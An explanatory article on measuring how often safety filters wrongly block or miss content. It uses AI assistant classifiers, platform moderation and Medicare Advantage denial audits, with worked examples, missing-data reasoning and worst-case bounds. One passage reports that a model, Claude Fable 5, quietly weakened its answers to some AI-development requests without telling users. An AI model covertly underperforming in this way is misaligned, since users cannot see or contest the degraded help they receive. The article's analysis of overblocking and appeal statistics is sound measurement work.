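# Estimating a safety filter's error rates from appeals, reports and random audits

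## What is a safety filter's error rate, and how much of it do appeals and reports show?

A safety filter is an automated system that blocks, reroutes or removes requests, outputs, content or accounts that it classifies as breaking a safety policy. AI companies run such filters on users' requests and their models' answers, and social media platforms run them on posts, comments and accounts. All of these filters stop some things that the policy allows and let through some that it forbids. The operator's logs record what the filter decided but not whether it was right, so the operator cannot calculate an error rate from the logs alone.

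Complaints are an easy way to find some of a safety filter's errors. People who think a block was a mistake may appeal it, and people who come across something harmful may report it. But people decide for themselves whether to complain, so the cases they raise can be very different from the rest. The main alternative is a random audit, in which reviewers check randomly chosen cases, whether or not anyone complained about them.

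### How an appeal or a report arises

The AI company Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that it runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. It describes these as smaller AI systems that detect particular kinds of task or harmful output. When a classifier fires, for example on a question about malware or virology, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. After a block, the user can edit the message and retry, change models, or send feedback. This feedback is not quite an appeal, because Anthropic doesn't promise to review the decision. *User Appeals*, a guide from the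 Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), calls it a disagreement report.

Removed posts have a more formal appeals process. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, Facebook and Instagram notify the author and, for most kinds of violation, offer another review. The post stays hidden in the meantime. If the reviewer disagrees with the removal, a second reviewer makes the final decision; otherwise, the removal stands. Anthropic asks Claude users who want to appeal a ban to log in with the banned account and fill in a form there.

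Reports can reveal the opposite mistake, because users flag posts that the filter let through. On some platforms, they can also appeal if the platform doesn't act on their report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both user reporting and the company's own detection for the Claude features covered by the act, an EU law on online services. Reports are scarcer for AI assistants than for social media because often the only person who sees a harmful answer is the one who asked for it.

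### What counts as wrong

A decision counts as correct here if it follows from the written policy, correctly applied. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) uses the same standard: a removal is wrong if it conflicts with the platform's own policy, in the version then in force and on the same evidence. The paper says explicitly that this is not an outside standard of truth. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, also checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own rules (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

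Because errors are measured against the written policy, a bad policy applied faithfully produces no wrongful blocks, however many people it hurts. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* treats a policy that does not fit its goals as a separate problem from reviewers or software misapplying the policy. Anthropic deliberately sets some classifiers to fire on requests that are probably benign, and such a block is still wrongful if the written policy allows the request. TSPA also notes that platforms may judge an appeal under rules that changed after the original decision, in which case a successful appeal does not necessarily reveal a mistake.

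### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

In this invented example, an AI assistant receives 1,000,000 requests. The policy forbids 5,000 of them, and the assistant's filter blocks 10,000. An operator would normally know only the totals in the last column.

| | Policy forbids it | Policy allows it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 4,000 correct blocks | 6,000 wrongful blocks | 10,000 |
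| Let through | 1,000 missed harms | 989,000 correctly let through | 990,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates describe the mistakes:

- The **wrongful share** is wrongful blocks divided by all blocks: 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%. It equals one minus precision, the figure that platforms more often publish.
- The **false positive rate** is wrongful blocks divided by everything that the filter should have allowed: 6,000 / 995,000 = 0.6%.
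- The **miss rate** is missed harms divided by everything that the filter should have blocked: 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%. It equals one minus recall.

The wrongful share and the false positive rate are both calculated from the same 6,000 wrongful blocks, but the wrongful share is about a hundred times larger. The wrongful blocks cancel when one rate is divided by the other, so the ratio is allowed requests divided by blocks, here 995,000 / 10,000, or 99.5. The gap is therefore wide whenever a filter blocks only a small part of a mostly harmless stream. Someone looking at a block notice needs the wrongful share to know how likely it is that the filter erred, while someone deciding whether to use the assistant for ordinary work cares more about the false positive rate.

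Meta's platforms show a similar contrast. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten removals, but less than one in a thousand pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram. The second figure divides by all content rather than only allowed content, but this makes little difference because Meta removes less than 1% of all content. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

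A single overall error rate would be worse than either. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* defines error rate as the percentage of decisions that are incorrect. In the example, that is 7,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.7%. A filter that blocked nothing would have a lower error rate, 0.5%, because it would be wrong only about the 5,000 forbidden requests.

Suppose 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal, which makes 300 appeals, and 1% of rightly blocked users appeal, which makes 40. The selection ratio, meaning the first appeal rate divided by the second, is 5. If the reviewers never err, they grant the 300 and reject the 40. The **overturn rate**, meaning successful appeals divided by all appeals decided, is then 300 / 340, or 88%, even though 60% of all blocks were wrong.

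TSPA calls the 88% figure the successful appeal rate and uses "overturn rate" for overturned decisions as a share of either all decisions or all actions taken. As a share of all actions taken, the same filter's overturn rate is 300 / 10,000, or 3%. Two companies' overturn rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Suppose also that people report 2% of the harms the filter misses, or 20 cases. Appeals and reports together then reveal 320 of the filter's 7,000 mistakes, fewer than one in twenty.

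The example assumes a plausible level of participation, with users appealing 3.4% of blocks. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals for January to June 2026, or about 3.5%. It also reports 42,000 overturned bans, so about 11% of those appeals succeeded, compared with 88% in the example. Bans may be much more accurate than the example's blocks, or rightly banned people may appeal more readily than rightly blocked ones, and the three counts are compatible with both explanations.

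### Who appeals and who does not

People can appeal a filter's decision only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, at its release in June, would quietly weaken its answers to some requests about advanced AI development, so a user could get a worse answer without knowing there was anything to appeal. Anthropic now lists these requests among those where users can see that the model has changed. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell people why their content or account was restricted and how to contest the decision (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). But Traficom's *Are you aware of your rights online?*, a Finnish survey of 3,000 adults in late 2025, found that only 44% of those whose content or account a service had restricted received reasons, and 16% received no notification.

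The decision must also be eligible for appeal. Meta offers no appeal for the most serious categories, such as child exploitation imagery. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and only about half fell within its scope and contained enough information to process. Even people with a right to appeal may not know it, and many don't appeal even when far more is at stake than one chatbot answer. The Commonwealth Fund (2026), a US health research foundation, found that only about half of people denied health coverage appeal. Those who don't are often unsure whether they can or doubt that it would help. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the survey, 56% of those who did not appeal were not sure they had the right and 34% were not sure whom to contact.

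*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of effort in a randomised experiment with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a Reddit community of more than 29 million users. Over four months, 880 banned users who appealed were randomly assigned to two groups. The 438 in the control group messaged the moderators as usual. The other 442 had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules before any moderator saw their appeal. The form took a median of just under five minutes, and only 131 people finished it.

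The moderators granted 48 appeals in the control group and 42 in the group with the form, a difference well within chance. But as a share of the appeals that moderators could see, successful appeals rose from 11% to 32%. The form's few extra questions roughly tripled the overturn rate because people with weak cases gave up more often, while the accuracy of the bans stayed the same. These moderators also looked for remorse and a willingness to follow the rules, so a granted appeal was often a second chance rather than an admission of error, but this doesn't change the form's effect on the rate.

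The stakes also affect whether people appeal. Atreja and colleagues note that banned Reddit users can still read the community, while a Facebook group shuts banned members out entirely, and they expect people who are shut out to tolerate a longer form. At Appeals Centre Europe, 44% of eligible disputes came from people who wanted an account back and 16% from people who wanted a post back.

Language barriers can unintentionally keep people from filing appeals and reports. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most languages spoken in the EU, but offers its forms in only seven. Atreja and colleagues could not rule out that their English form had put off people whose first language was not English. At the Oversight Board, which gives independent rulings on Meta's decisions, 49.4% of the first 1.1 million cases came from the United States and Canada and 1.7% from sub-Saharan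 Africa, according to Tribune Online. These shares show which regions' complaints dominate the data, but without the number of removals in each region, they cannot show which regions appeal at a higher rate.

Fear may also keep people from appealing, but its effect is harder to measure. People who appeal invite the company to look more closely at them, and someone whose blocked question was about drugs, an illness or a weakness in their employer's network may not want anyone to read it again.

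Users of AI assistants probably don't report refusals mainly because it's quicker to reword the request, accept a weaker model's answer or go to a competitor. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can automatically send a refused request to another model, so the end user may never notice the refusal. For about an hour afterwards, the system can send later turns of that conversation directly to the second model, so the first model makes no decision on them that anyone could contest.

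People's sincere belief that they broke no rule is weak evidence that they are right. TSPA argues that people who appeal usually hold this belief, and that deliberate offenders seldom bother to appeal. But when Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, for *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. In a Meta programme for people who had broken a rule, nearly half of respondents said they had not known the rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. Many rightly blocked people therefore have a sincere complaint, and another filter's selection ratio might be far from the 5 assumed in the example.

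### Three ways for answers to be missing

Statisticians treat the unappealed blocks as missing data, because each was either correct or wrongful but nobody has checked which. How much they can learn from the checked cases depends on why the others went unchecked, and there are three possibilities.

Answers are **missing completely at random** if every block has the same chance of being checked. If 340 of the 10,000 blocks were picked by lottery, about 204 of them, or 60%, would be wrongful, though the exact number would vary by chance.

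Answers are **missing at random**, a confusingly similar name, if the chance of a check depends only on recorded facts about the case. Writing X for those facts, the condition is

P(checked | wrongful, X) = P(checked | correct, X).

Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 blocks concern cybersecurity and 5,000 concern biology, and that 4,000 of the cybersecurity blocks and 2,000 of the biology blocks are wrongful. Suppose also that users appeal 5% of cybersecurity blocks and 1% of biology blocks, whether or not the block was a mistake. The cybersecurity appeals then contain 200 wrongful blocks and 50 correct ones, and the biology appeals contain 20 wrongful blocks and 30 correct ones. Across both topics, 220 of the 300 appealed blocks are wrongful, or 73%, which is too high because cybersecurity blocks are overrepresented among appeals. Within each topic, however, the appeals give the correct wrongful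 share, 80% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. The operator knows that each topic accounts for half of all blocks, so it can average the two shares to get the correct overall figure of 60%.

Answers are **missing not at random** (MNAR) if the chance of a check depends on the unknown answer, even among cases that match on everything recorded. The original example is MNAR because wrongly blocked people appeal at 5% and rightly blocked people at 1%. With the same two topics, the cybersecurity appeals now contain 200 wrongful blocks and 10 correct ones, so 95% are wrongful. The biology appeals contain 100 and 30, so 77% are wrongful. Both shares are far above the true 80% and 40%, and averaging them by topic gives 86%, barely better than the raw 88%. Finer categories would not fix this as long as people know something about their own case that the operator has not recorded, such as why they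 asked.

The appeals alone are not enough to determine which of these situations holds. A worse filter, with about 8,824 wrongful blocks among its 10,000, would also produce 300 successful appeals and 40 failed ones if users appealed 3.4% of both wrongful and correct blocks. Missing reports cause the same problem, since the harms that people notice and report may differ from those that go unnoticed.

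### Answers that nobody has looked up, and answers that do not exist

For most blocked requests, a trained reviewer could supply the missing answer by reading the request, comparing it with the policy and judging whether the block was right. Medical researchers have long called this situation verification bias. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, but the rest still either have the disease or don't. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this alongside a closely related problem that machine-learning researchers call selective labels, where a prior decision determines whether an outcome becomes available.

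In the harder version of that problem, the missing outcomes can't be looked up because they never occurred. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the examples of bail, loans and hiring. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The decision-maker may also have acted on information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a judge who sees more than the recorded facts, so the defendants who get bail may differ from those who do not, even when their files look identical.

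Safety filters raise both kinds of question. A reviewer can usually tell from the text whether a blocked chemistry request broke the written policy, but not whether the person would have done harm with the answer, because the person never received it. Similarly, a reviewer can't observe what would have happened if a fraud filter had let a payment through, or what a banned account would have posted next month. All 7,000 mistakes in the running example can be judged from the text, since "wrong" there means wrong under the policy. The distinction is less clear when a policy depends on intent or consequences, because two people can send the same words for different purposes, and a reviewer who has only the words cannot tell them apart.

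## How far can the overturn rate be from the true error rate?

In Medicare Advantage, the overturn rate was almost 70 percentage points higher than the error rate. Medicare is the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run version. Its insurers require approval before some treatments, which is called prior authorization, and they deny some requests. In 2019, they overturned 82% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Reviewers who checked a random sample of denials from June of that year judged 13% to be wrong.

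The insurers' clinical staff review these requests, not an automated filter, but the data have the same gap. An insurer knows how each appeal ended but not whether the denials that nobody appealed were right. A denial corresponds to a block and is wrongful here if the request met Medicare's coverage rules.

### What a random sample of denials found

The 13% comes from *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The office picked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, and obtained a list of every denial they issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. It then drew 250 prior-authorization denials at random. To limit the number of files requested from the insurers with the most denials, it sampled about one denial in 100 from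 the two largest and about one in 21 from the nine smallest, and weighted the results to correct for this. Three cases were ineligible, and the other 247 represented about 12,273 denials.

Specialists in medical billing compared each case with the coverage rules. If the answer depended on whether the patient needed the treatment, a physician read the medical records. A physician who thought the treatment unnecessary could decide alone that the denial was correct. If the physician thought it necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the denial could count as wrongful. This procedure probably counted more wrongful denials as correct than correct denials as wrongful, because the panel checked mainly the findings that favoured patients.

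The office estimated that 13.3% of all denials were wrongful, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%, and that 2.8% were both wrongful and reversed within three months. About a fifth of the wrongful denials had therefore been reversed by the time it asked for the files.

The report describes all 30 wrongful denials in the sample. Insurers had reversed seven of them on appeal and two after other contact with the patient's doctor, and had left 21 in place. They had reversed every wrongful denial that was appealed, but most were never appealed.

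Doctors and hospitals did somewhat better in disputes over their own payments. In a parallel sample of refused payments for care already given, 18.1% of refusals were wrongful, and insurers reversed about a third of those within three months. One wrongful refusal happened because software picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider. The insurer noticed only when the inspector general asked for the file, then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

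### The same year's appeals

KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed the appeal figures that insurers must send to the government. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of prior-authorization denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.6% of the appealed denials. For every 1,000 denials, insurers received 75 appeals, granted about 61 and rejected about 14. The table compares three ways of estimating how many of the 1,000 denials were wrongful.

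| Method | Wrongful denials per 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| Apply the overturn rate to every denial | 816 |
| Review a random sample | 133 (interval 89 to 193) |
| Count successful appeals only | 61 |

Applying the overturn rate to every denial gives an error estimate about six times the audited figure, while counting only successful appeals gives less than half the audited figure.

The choice of who appeals could conceivably explain the whole gap, since doctors file many of these appeals and can often tell a hopeless case from a strong one. If every overturned denial was wrongful and every upheld one was correct, patients appealed 61 of the 133 wrongful denials (46%) but only 14 of the 867 correct ones (1.6%). The selection ratio would then be about 29, far above the 5 in the chatbot example.

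But it doesn't fit the audit. The inspector general estimated that only 28 of the 1,000 denials were both wrongful and reversed within three months, by any route. If insurers granted 61 appeals, at least 33 of them probably involved denials that the reviewers would have called correct. The comparison is rough, because KFF's figures cover all insurers for the whole year and count partial reversals. The interval around the 28 also runs from 14 to 57, almost reaching 61. Still, a large part of the gap seems to have nothing to do with who appeals, and many successful appeals may not have exposed an error.

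### Why insurers overturn denials that were correct

A doctor can send new documents with an appeal. KFF notes that a high overturn rate could mean that the original requests lacked the paperwork to justify the treatment. In that case, both the denial and the reversal may have been correct given the evidence the insurer had at the time. The same thing happens when someone appeals a blocked chatbot request and explains for the first time that they teach toxicology.

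A denial can still have been wrong even if it was overturned after new documents arrived. One patient in the inspector general's sample, an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining, waited five weeks for a scan. Her insurer reversed its denial after her doctor appealed and sent more information, but the physicians who reviewed the case found that the original request had already contained enough. Insurers also denied some requests over supposedly missing records that were already in the file. To learn about errors from appeals, an operator therefore needs to record whether the reviewer relied on anything new and whether the original file would have been enough without it.

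The auditors and the insurers also applied different standards. The inspector general asked whether a request met Medicare's coverage rules, while many insurers had added their own criteria. One refused a chest scan for a 64-year-old with heart disease because the patient had not had an X-ray first, although Medicare's rule on such scans states that no other tests are needed first. Officials at the agency that runs Medicare told the inspector general that insurers may add criteria if these are based on evidence and don't contradict Medicare's rules. This guidance was too vague for the inspector general to determine which denials the agency would have accepted.

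This uncertainty affects a large part of the 13%. Insurers' own criteria were at least part of the reason for 17 of the 30 wrongful denials in the sample. If the agency had approved all of those criteria, up to 17 cases would no longer have counted as errors, and the estimate might have fallen by more than half. A random sample removes the bias from who appeals, but someone still has to decide which rules the reviewers should apply. For plans from 2024 onwards, a federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, so the 2019 estimate can't be assumed to hold for those plans.

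Insurers may also grant appeals to avoid independent review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that losing at that stage harms the plan's star rating, the government's public score of its quality. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to grant the ones it gets. A platform that restored every account whose owner appealed would have an overturn rate of 100%, however accurate its bans were.

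Other insurance markets offer some support for this explanation. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal marketplace for individual insurance, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends rejected appeals to an outside medical reviewer. But KFF also reports the inspector general's more favourable interpretation that the prospect of outside review makes insurers check their own denials more carefully. If so, the extra reversals would correct real mistakes. The markets also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison can't show whether insurers are reviewing denials more carefully or just giving in to appeals.

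The overturn rate also depends heavily on the stage of appeal. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers themselves overturned 83.2% of appealed prior-authorization denials. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* found that independent reviewers at the next stage overturned only 3.0% that year, down from 7.1% in 2016. These reviewers see only the denials that insurers upheld, so many of the original denials could still have been wrong despite the low rate.

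### What changes between years, insurers and treatments

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The overturn rate had barely changed since 2019, but because people appealed a larger share of denials, successful appeals rose from about 6% of all denials to about 9%. The rise could mean that insurers made more mistakes or that patients challenged a larger share of insurers' mistakes.

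The 67% for 2025 is not directly comparable with the much higher earlier figures because KFF calculated it differently, using percentages that the six largest insurers published on their websites. It excludes urgent requests and weights each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One decides 900 appeals and overturns the denial in 90% of them, while the other decides 100 and overturns 40%. Together they overturn 850 of 1,000 denials, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Real insurers differ enough for the weighting to matter. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. In 2024, people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, compared with 19.9% at CVS Health. The companies were not required to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can use these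 reports to recalculate the 2025 figure the old way.

Treatments differ just as much. In 2026, the inspector general published two studies of the outcomes of requests for further care made by patients leaving hospital in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the nursing study covered 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a response from LeadingAge, an association of care providers. The first three columns of figures below are the inspector general's, as KFF reported them, and the last is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

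| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned on appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rates range from 36% to 95%, but successful appeals are a similar share of all denials in each row. Neither column shows what share of denials were wrongful. Insurers denied most requests for long-term hospitals and lost relatively few appeals over them. Their denials may have been sound, or they may have defended them harder because this care costs the most. For inpatient rehabilitation, individual insurers' overturn rates ranged from 14% to 86%, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

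The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) infers from the 95% overturn rate only that insurers at first refused some patients care they needed. The office is also concerned about the denials that nobody appealed, but it doesn't estimate how many were wrongful. According to LeadingAge, it plans to review a sample of case files from this kind of care, which could provide an estimate. The 2019 audit can't provide one because it found too few wrongful denials to estimate a separate rate for each type of treatment.

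### The claim that an AI tool has a "90% error rate"

A lawsuit over one insurer's AI tool shows how an overturn rate can come to be described as an error rate. The tool, nH Predict, is from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It predicts how much care a patient will need after hospital by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case that began in a Minnesota federal court in late 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used these predictions to override doctors. The first paragraph of their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knows the tool "has a 90% error rate".

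The complaint's only support for this is a later allegation, made "upon information and belief", that internal appeals and administrative judges reverse more than 90% of denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something their clients believe but can't yet prove. The allegation seems to refer to all denials, but the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so it must mean more than 90% of appealed denials.

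We can learn very little about the tool from the complaint's two figures. Out of a million denials, they imply 2,000 appeals and about 1,800 reversals, with no information about the other 998,000 denials. The 0.2% appeal rate is also the wrong figure for these patients, because it comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans. People appealed between 7.5% and 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials each year from 2019 to 2024. But even at the 18% appeal rate for nursing facilities, more than four-fifths of denials go unexamined.

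Newer evidence supports the plaintiffs' claim about reversals, at least for admission to nursing facilities. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed in June 2024. naviHealth, which several insurers use, handled half of all the requests. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. LeadingAge treats the 97% as a measure of how often algorithms get the decision wrong.

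The high overturn rate may have more to do with how insurers handle these appeals than with one company's software, because almost every appeal succeeded whether or not naviHealth had made the decision. In the same data, naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 12% overall, so it accounted for about 58% of the denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, insurers must have overturned roughly 92% of the other appealed denials to produce the overall rate of 95%.

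The figure also leaves out the requests that naviHealth approved. It approved 86% of requests, so even if every denial was wrongful, those mistakes would make up 14% of its decisions. Any wrongful approvals would add to its error rate. A denial is also the insurer's decision, while nH Predict forecasts how much care someone will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplined employees who departed from the forecasts, which would make the decisions and the forecasts hard to tell apart in practice. Measuring the tool's own error rate would require comparing its forecasts with the care that patients turned out to need, in a random sample that included approvals.

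None of this clears the tool or the company. When nearly every appeal succeeds, the first review is either often wrong or not worth defending, and patients wait in hospital during the appeal. The denials delayed care by an average of five or six days, according to KFF. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that the case has survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information. If the plaintiffs obtain records of individual forecasts, those would be much better evidence about accuracy than the appeals are.

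### Similar gaps outside health insurance

Several causes are mixed together in the Medicare Advantage figures, but the Reddit experiment isolates one of them. It randomly assigned some banned users a longer appeal form, so the difference in overturn rates came from the form and not from the bans. A platform that introduced such a form could report a tripled overturn rate even if its ban decisions stayed the same.

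At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' claims to disability and other benefits, random audits may have been a more misleading measure of error than court appeals, because the auditors were too lenient. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. The board's internal reviewers checked a random, and therefore representative, sample of decisions and found errors in only a small minority, while the court sent back most of the cases that reached it. Veterans with strong cases were presumably more likely to go to court, which would explain some of the difference. But the internal reviewers also used a more forgiving standard than the court did, and decisions that had been through their review were about as likely as others to be sent back.

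The largest published totals come from the EU, where the Digital Services Act gives users a right to contest moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's two-year summary of the act, users contested about 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or roughly 50 million. The 30% is an overturn rate for the whole industry, and it leaves out every decision that nobody contested. It also combines platforms whose appeals take one click with platforms that require a written explanation, so a change in one large company's appeal form could change the overall rate. The act also lets people contest a platform's refusal to act on their report, so a reversal can mean either that the platform had left up something harmful or that it had taken down something harmless.

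Appeals Centre Europe's reversal rate is even further from an error rate, because it covers only disputes that people took to an outside body. The centre has also ruled for users by default when platforms failed to supply the disputed content, so some reversals happened without anyone comparing the post with the platform's rules.

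## What can be concluded without knowing who appeals or reports?

An operator that knows nothing about who appeals can still work out a minimum and a maximum for the wrongful share. In the running example, reviewers granted 300 of the 340 appeals, and nobody checked the other 9,660 blocks. If all the unchecked blocks were correct, only the 300 reversed blocks were wrongful, which gives a minimum of 3%. If all the unchecked blocks were wrongful, the total was 9,960, which gives a maximum of 99.6%. The true share, 60%, lies within this range, but the range covers almost every possible value.

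Such a limit is called a bound, and the true rate cannot cross it if the stated assumptions hold. The only assumption so far is that reviewers decided the 340 appeals correctly. Extra assumptions can bring the bounds closer together, but if one of them is false, the true rate may lie outside the bounds.

### Worst-case bounds

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces the method to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. In his example, researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share have a home six months later, but by then can find only some of the sample. Suppose they find 60% of the sample, and half of those people, or 30% of the sample, have a home. The share for the whole sample is then 30% if none of the missing people has a home and 70% if all of them do. Economists call these worst-case bounds because they assume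 nothing about the missing people.

For blocks, the calculation is

wrongful share = P(appealed) × P(wrongful | appealed) + P(not appealed) × P(wrongful | not appealed).

In the running example, this comes to 0.034 × 0.882 + 0.966 × q, where q is the unknown wrongful share among the blocks nobody appealed. Setting q to 0 gives the lower bound, 3%, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, 99.6%. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of blocks nobody appealed, here 96.6 percentage points.

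More data of the same kind would not narrow the bounds. A million blocks with 34,000 appeals would give the same bounds if reviewers granted the same proportion. Molinari contrasts the width of such bounds with ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. To bring the bounds within ten points of each other, people would have to appeal 90% of all blocks. But if the same reviewers had checked 340 blocks chosen at random, they could have estimated the share of wrongful blocks at roughly 55% to 65%.

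The bounds on the false positive rate are much tighter, because the filter blocks only 1% of requests. It wrongly blocked at most 9,960 of the million requests. Even if half of the 990,000 requests it let through were forbidden, the false positive rate could not exceed 9,960 / 504,960, or about 2%. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the filter rarely blocks a legitimate request, but has almost no idea whether a typical block was right.

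### Anthropic's account bans

Worst-case bounds on the wrongful share of Anthropic's account bans are almost as wide as those in the example. The counts that Anthropic (2026) published for January to June 2026 give an overturn rate of 10.6% among appealed bans, but overturned bans made up only 0.37% of all 11.4 million bans. The wrongful share could be anywhere from 0.37%, if every unappealed ban was correct, to 96.9%, if the only correct bans were the 356,000 that people appealed without success.

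The table adds three earlier half-years. The counts for late 2025 come from Anthropic (2026), those for early 2025 from Anthropic (2025) and those for late 2024 from Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Lower bound on wrongful share | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% | 96.9% |
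| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% | 95.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% | 96.5% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% | 96.9% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to restore them. The upper bound barely moved because it depends mostly on the share of bans that are appealed, which stayed between 3% and 5%.

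Not all of these bans are safety decisions, either. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated usage policy violations, accounts created from unsupported locations and terms of service violations as reasons for a ban. Its *Identity Verification on Claude* adds use by people under 18. A banned adult might get an account back by proving their age, but that wouldn't show how well Anthropic detects requests for help with malware. The company's 2025 updates mentioned only usage policy violations as a reason for bans, while the 2026 updates also name the terms of service and supported regions. The rows may count different kinds of ban, or Anthropic may only have described the same bans more fully.

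Timing also affects the lower bound, because Anthropic counts the bans it overturned during each half-year, and some of those bans may date from an earlier one. In principle, all 42,000 could be older bans, which would make the lower bound for early 2026 zero. Adding up the two years mostly solves this. Anthropic banned 14.64 million accounts in that time and overturned 46,200 bans, or 0.32%. Only reversals of bans from before July 2024 could distort this figure, and most of those would probably fall in the first half-year, when the company overturned just 1,500 bans. Without those 1,500, the figure would still be 0.31%.

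The upper bound is also uncertain, because Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it received but not the number it decided. Its help page warns of slow replies, so some appeals may still have been undecided. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting for a decision, only 256,000 bans would have been upheld on review. The upper bound would rise to 97.8%, and the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 14%.

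### Successful appeals as a minimum

A lower bound of 0.37% is not much use for estimating how accurate the bans are, but it can show that a company has broken a promise of a lower error rate. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta build a test on this idea. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not yet tried the test on a platform's records.

They start with a group of removals, such as everything that one filter removed under one policy in one market in a given month. Each successful appeal identifies a removal that the platform itself later judged wrong. The number of successful appeals therefore can't exceed the number of wrongful removals, as long as three conditions hold:

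- Every reversal belongs to a removal in the group, whenever the reversal happened.
- The platform counts each removal only once, even if it reversed the decision twice.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence as the first and applied the same version of the policy, just as strictly.

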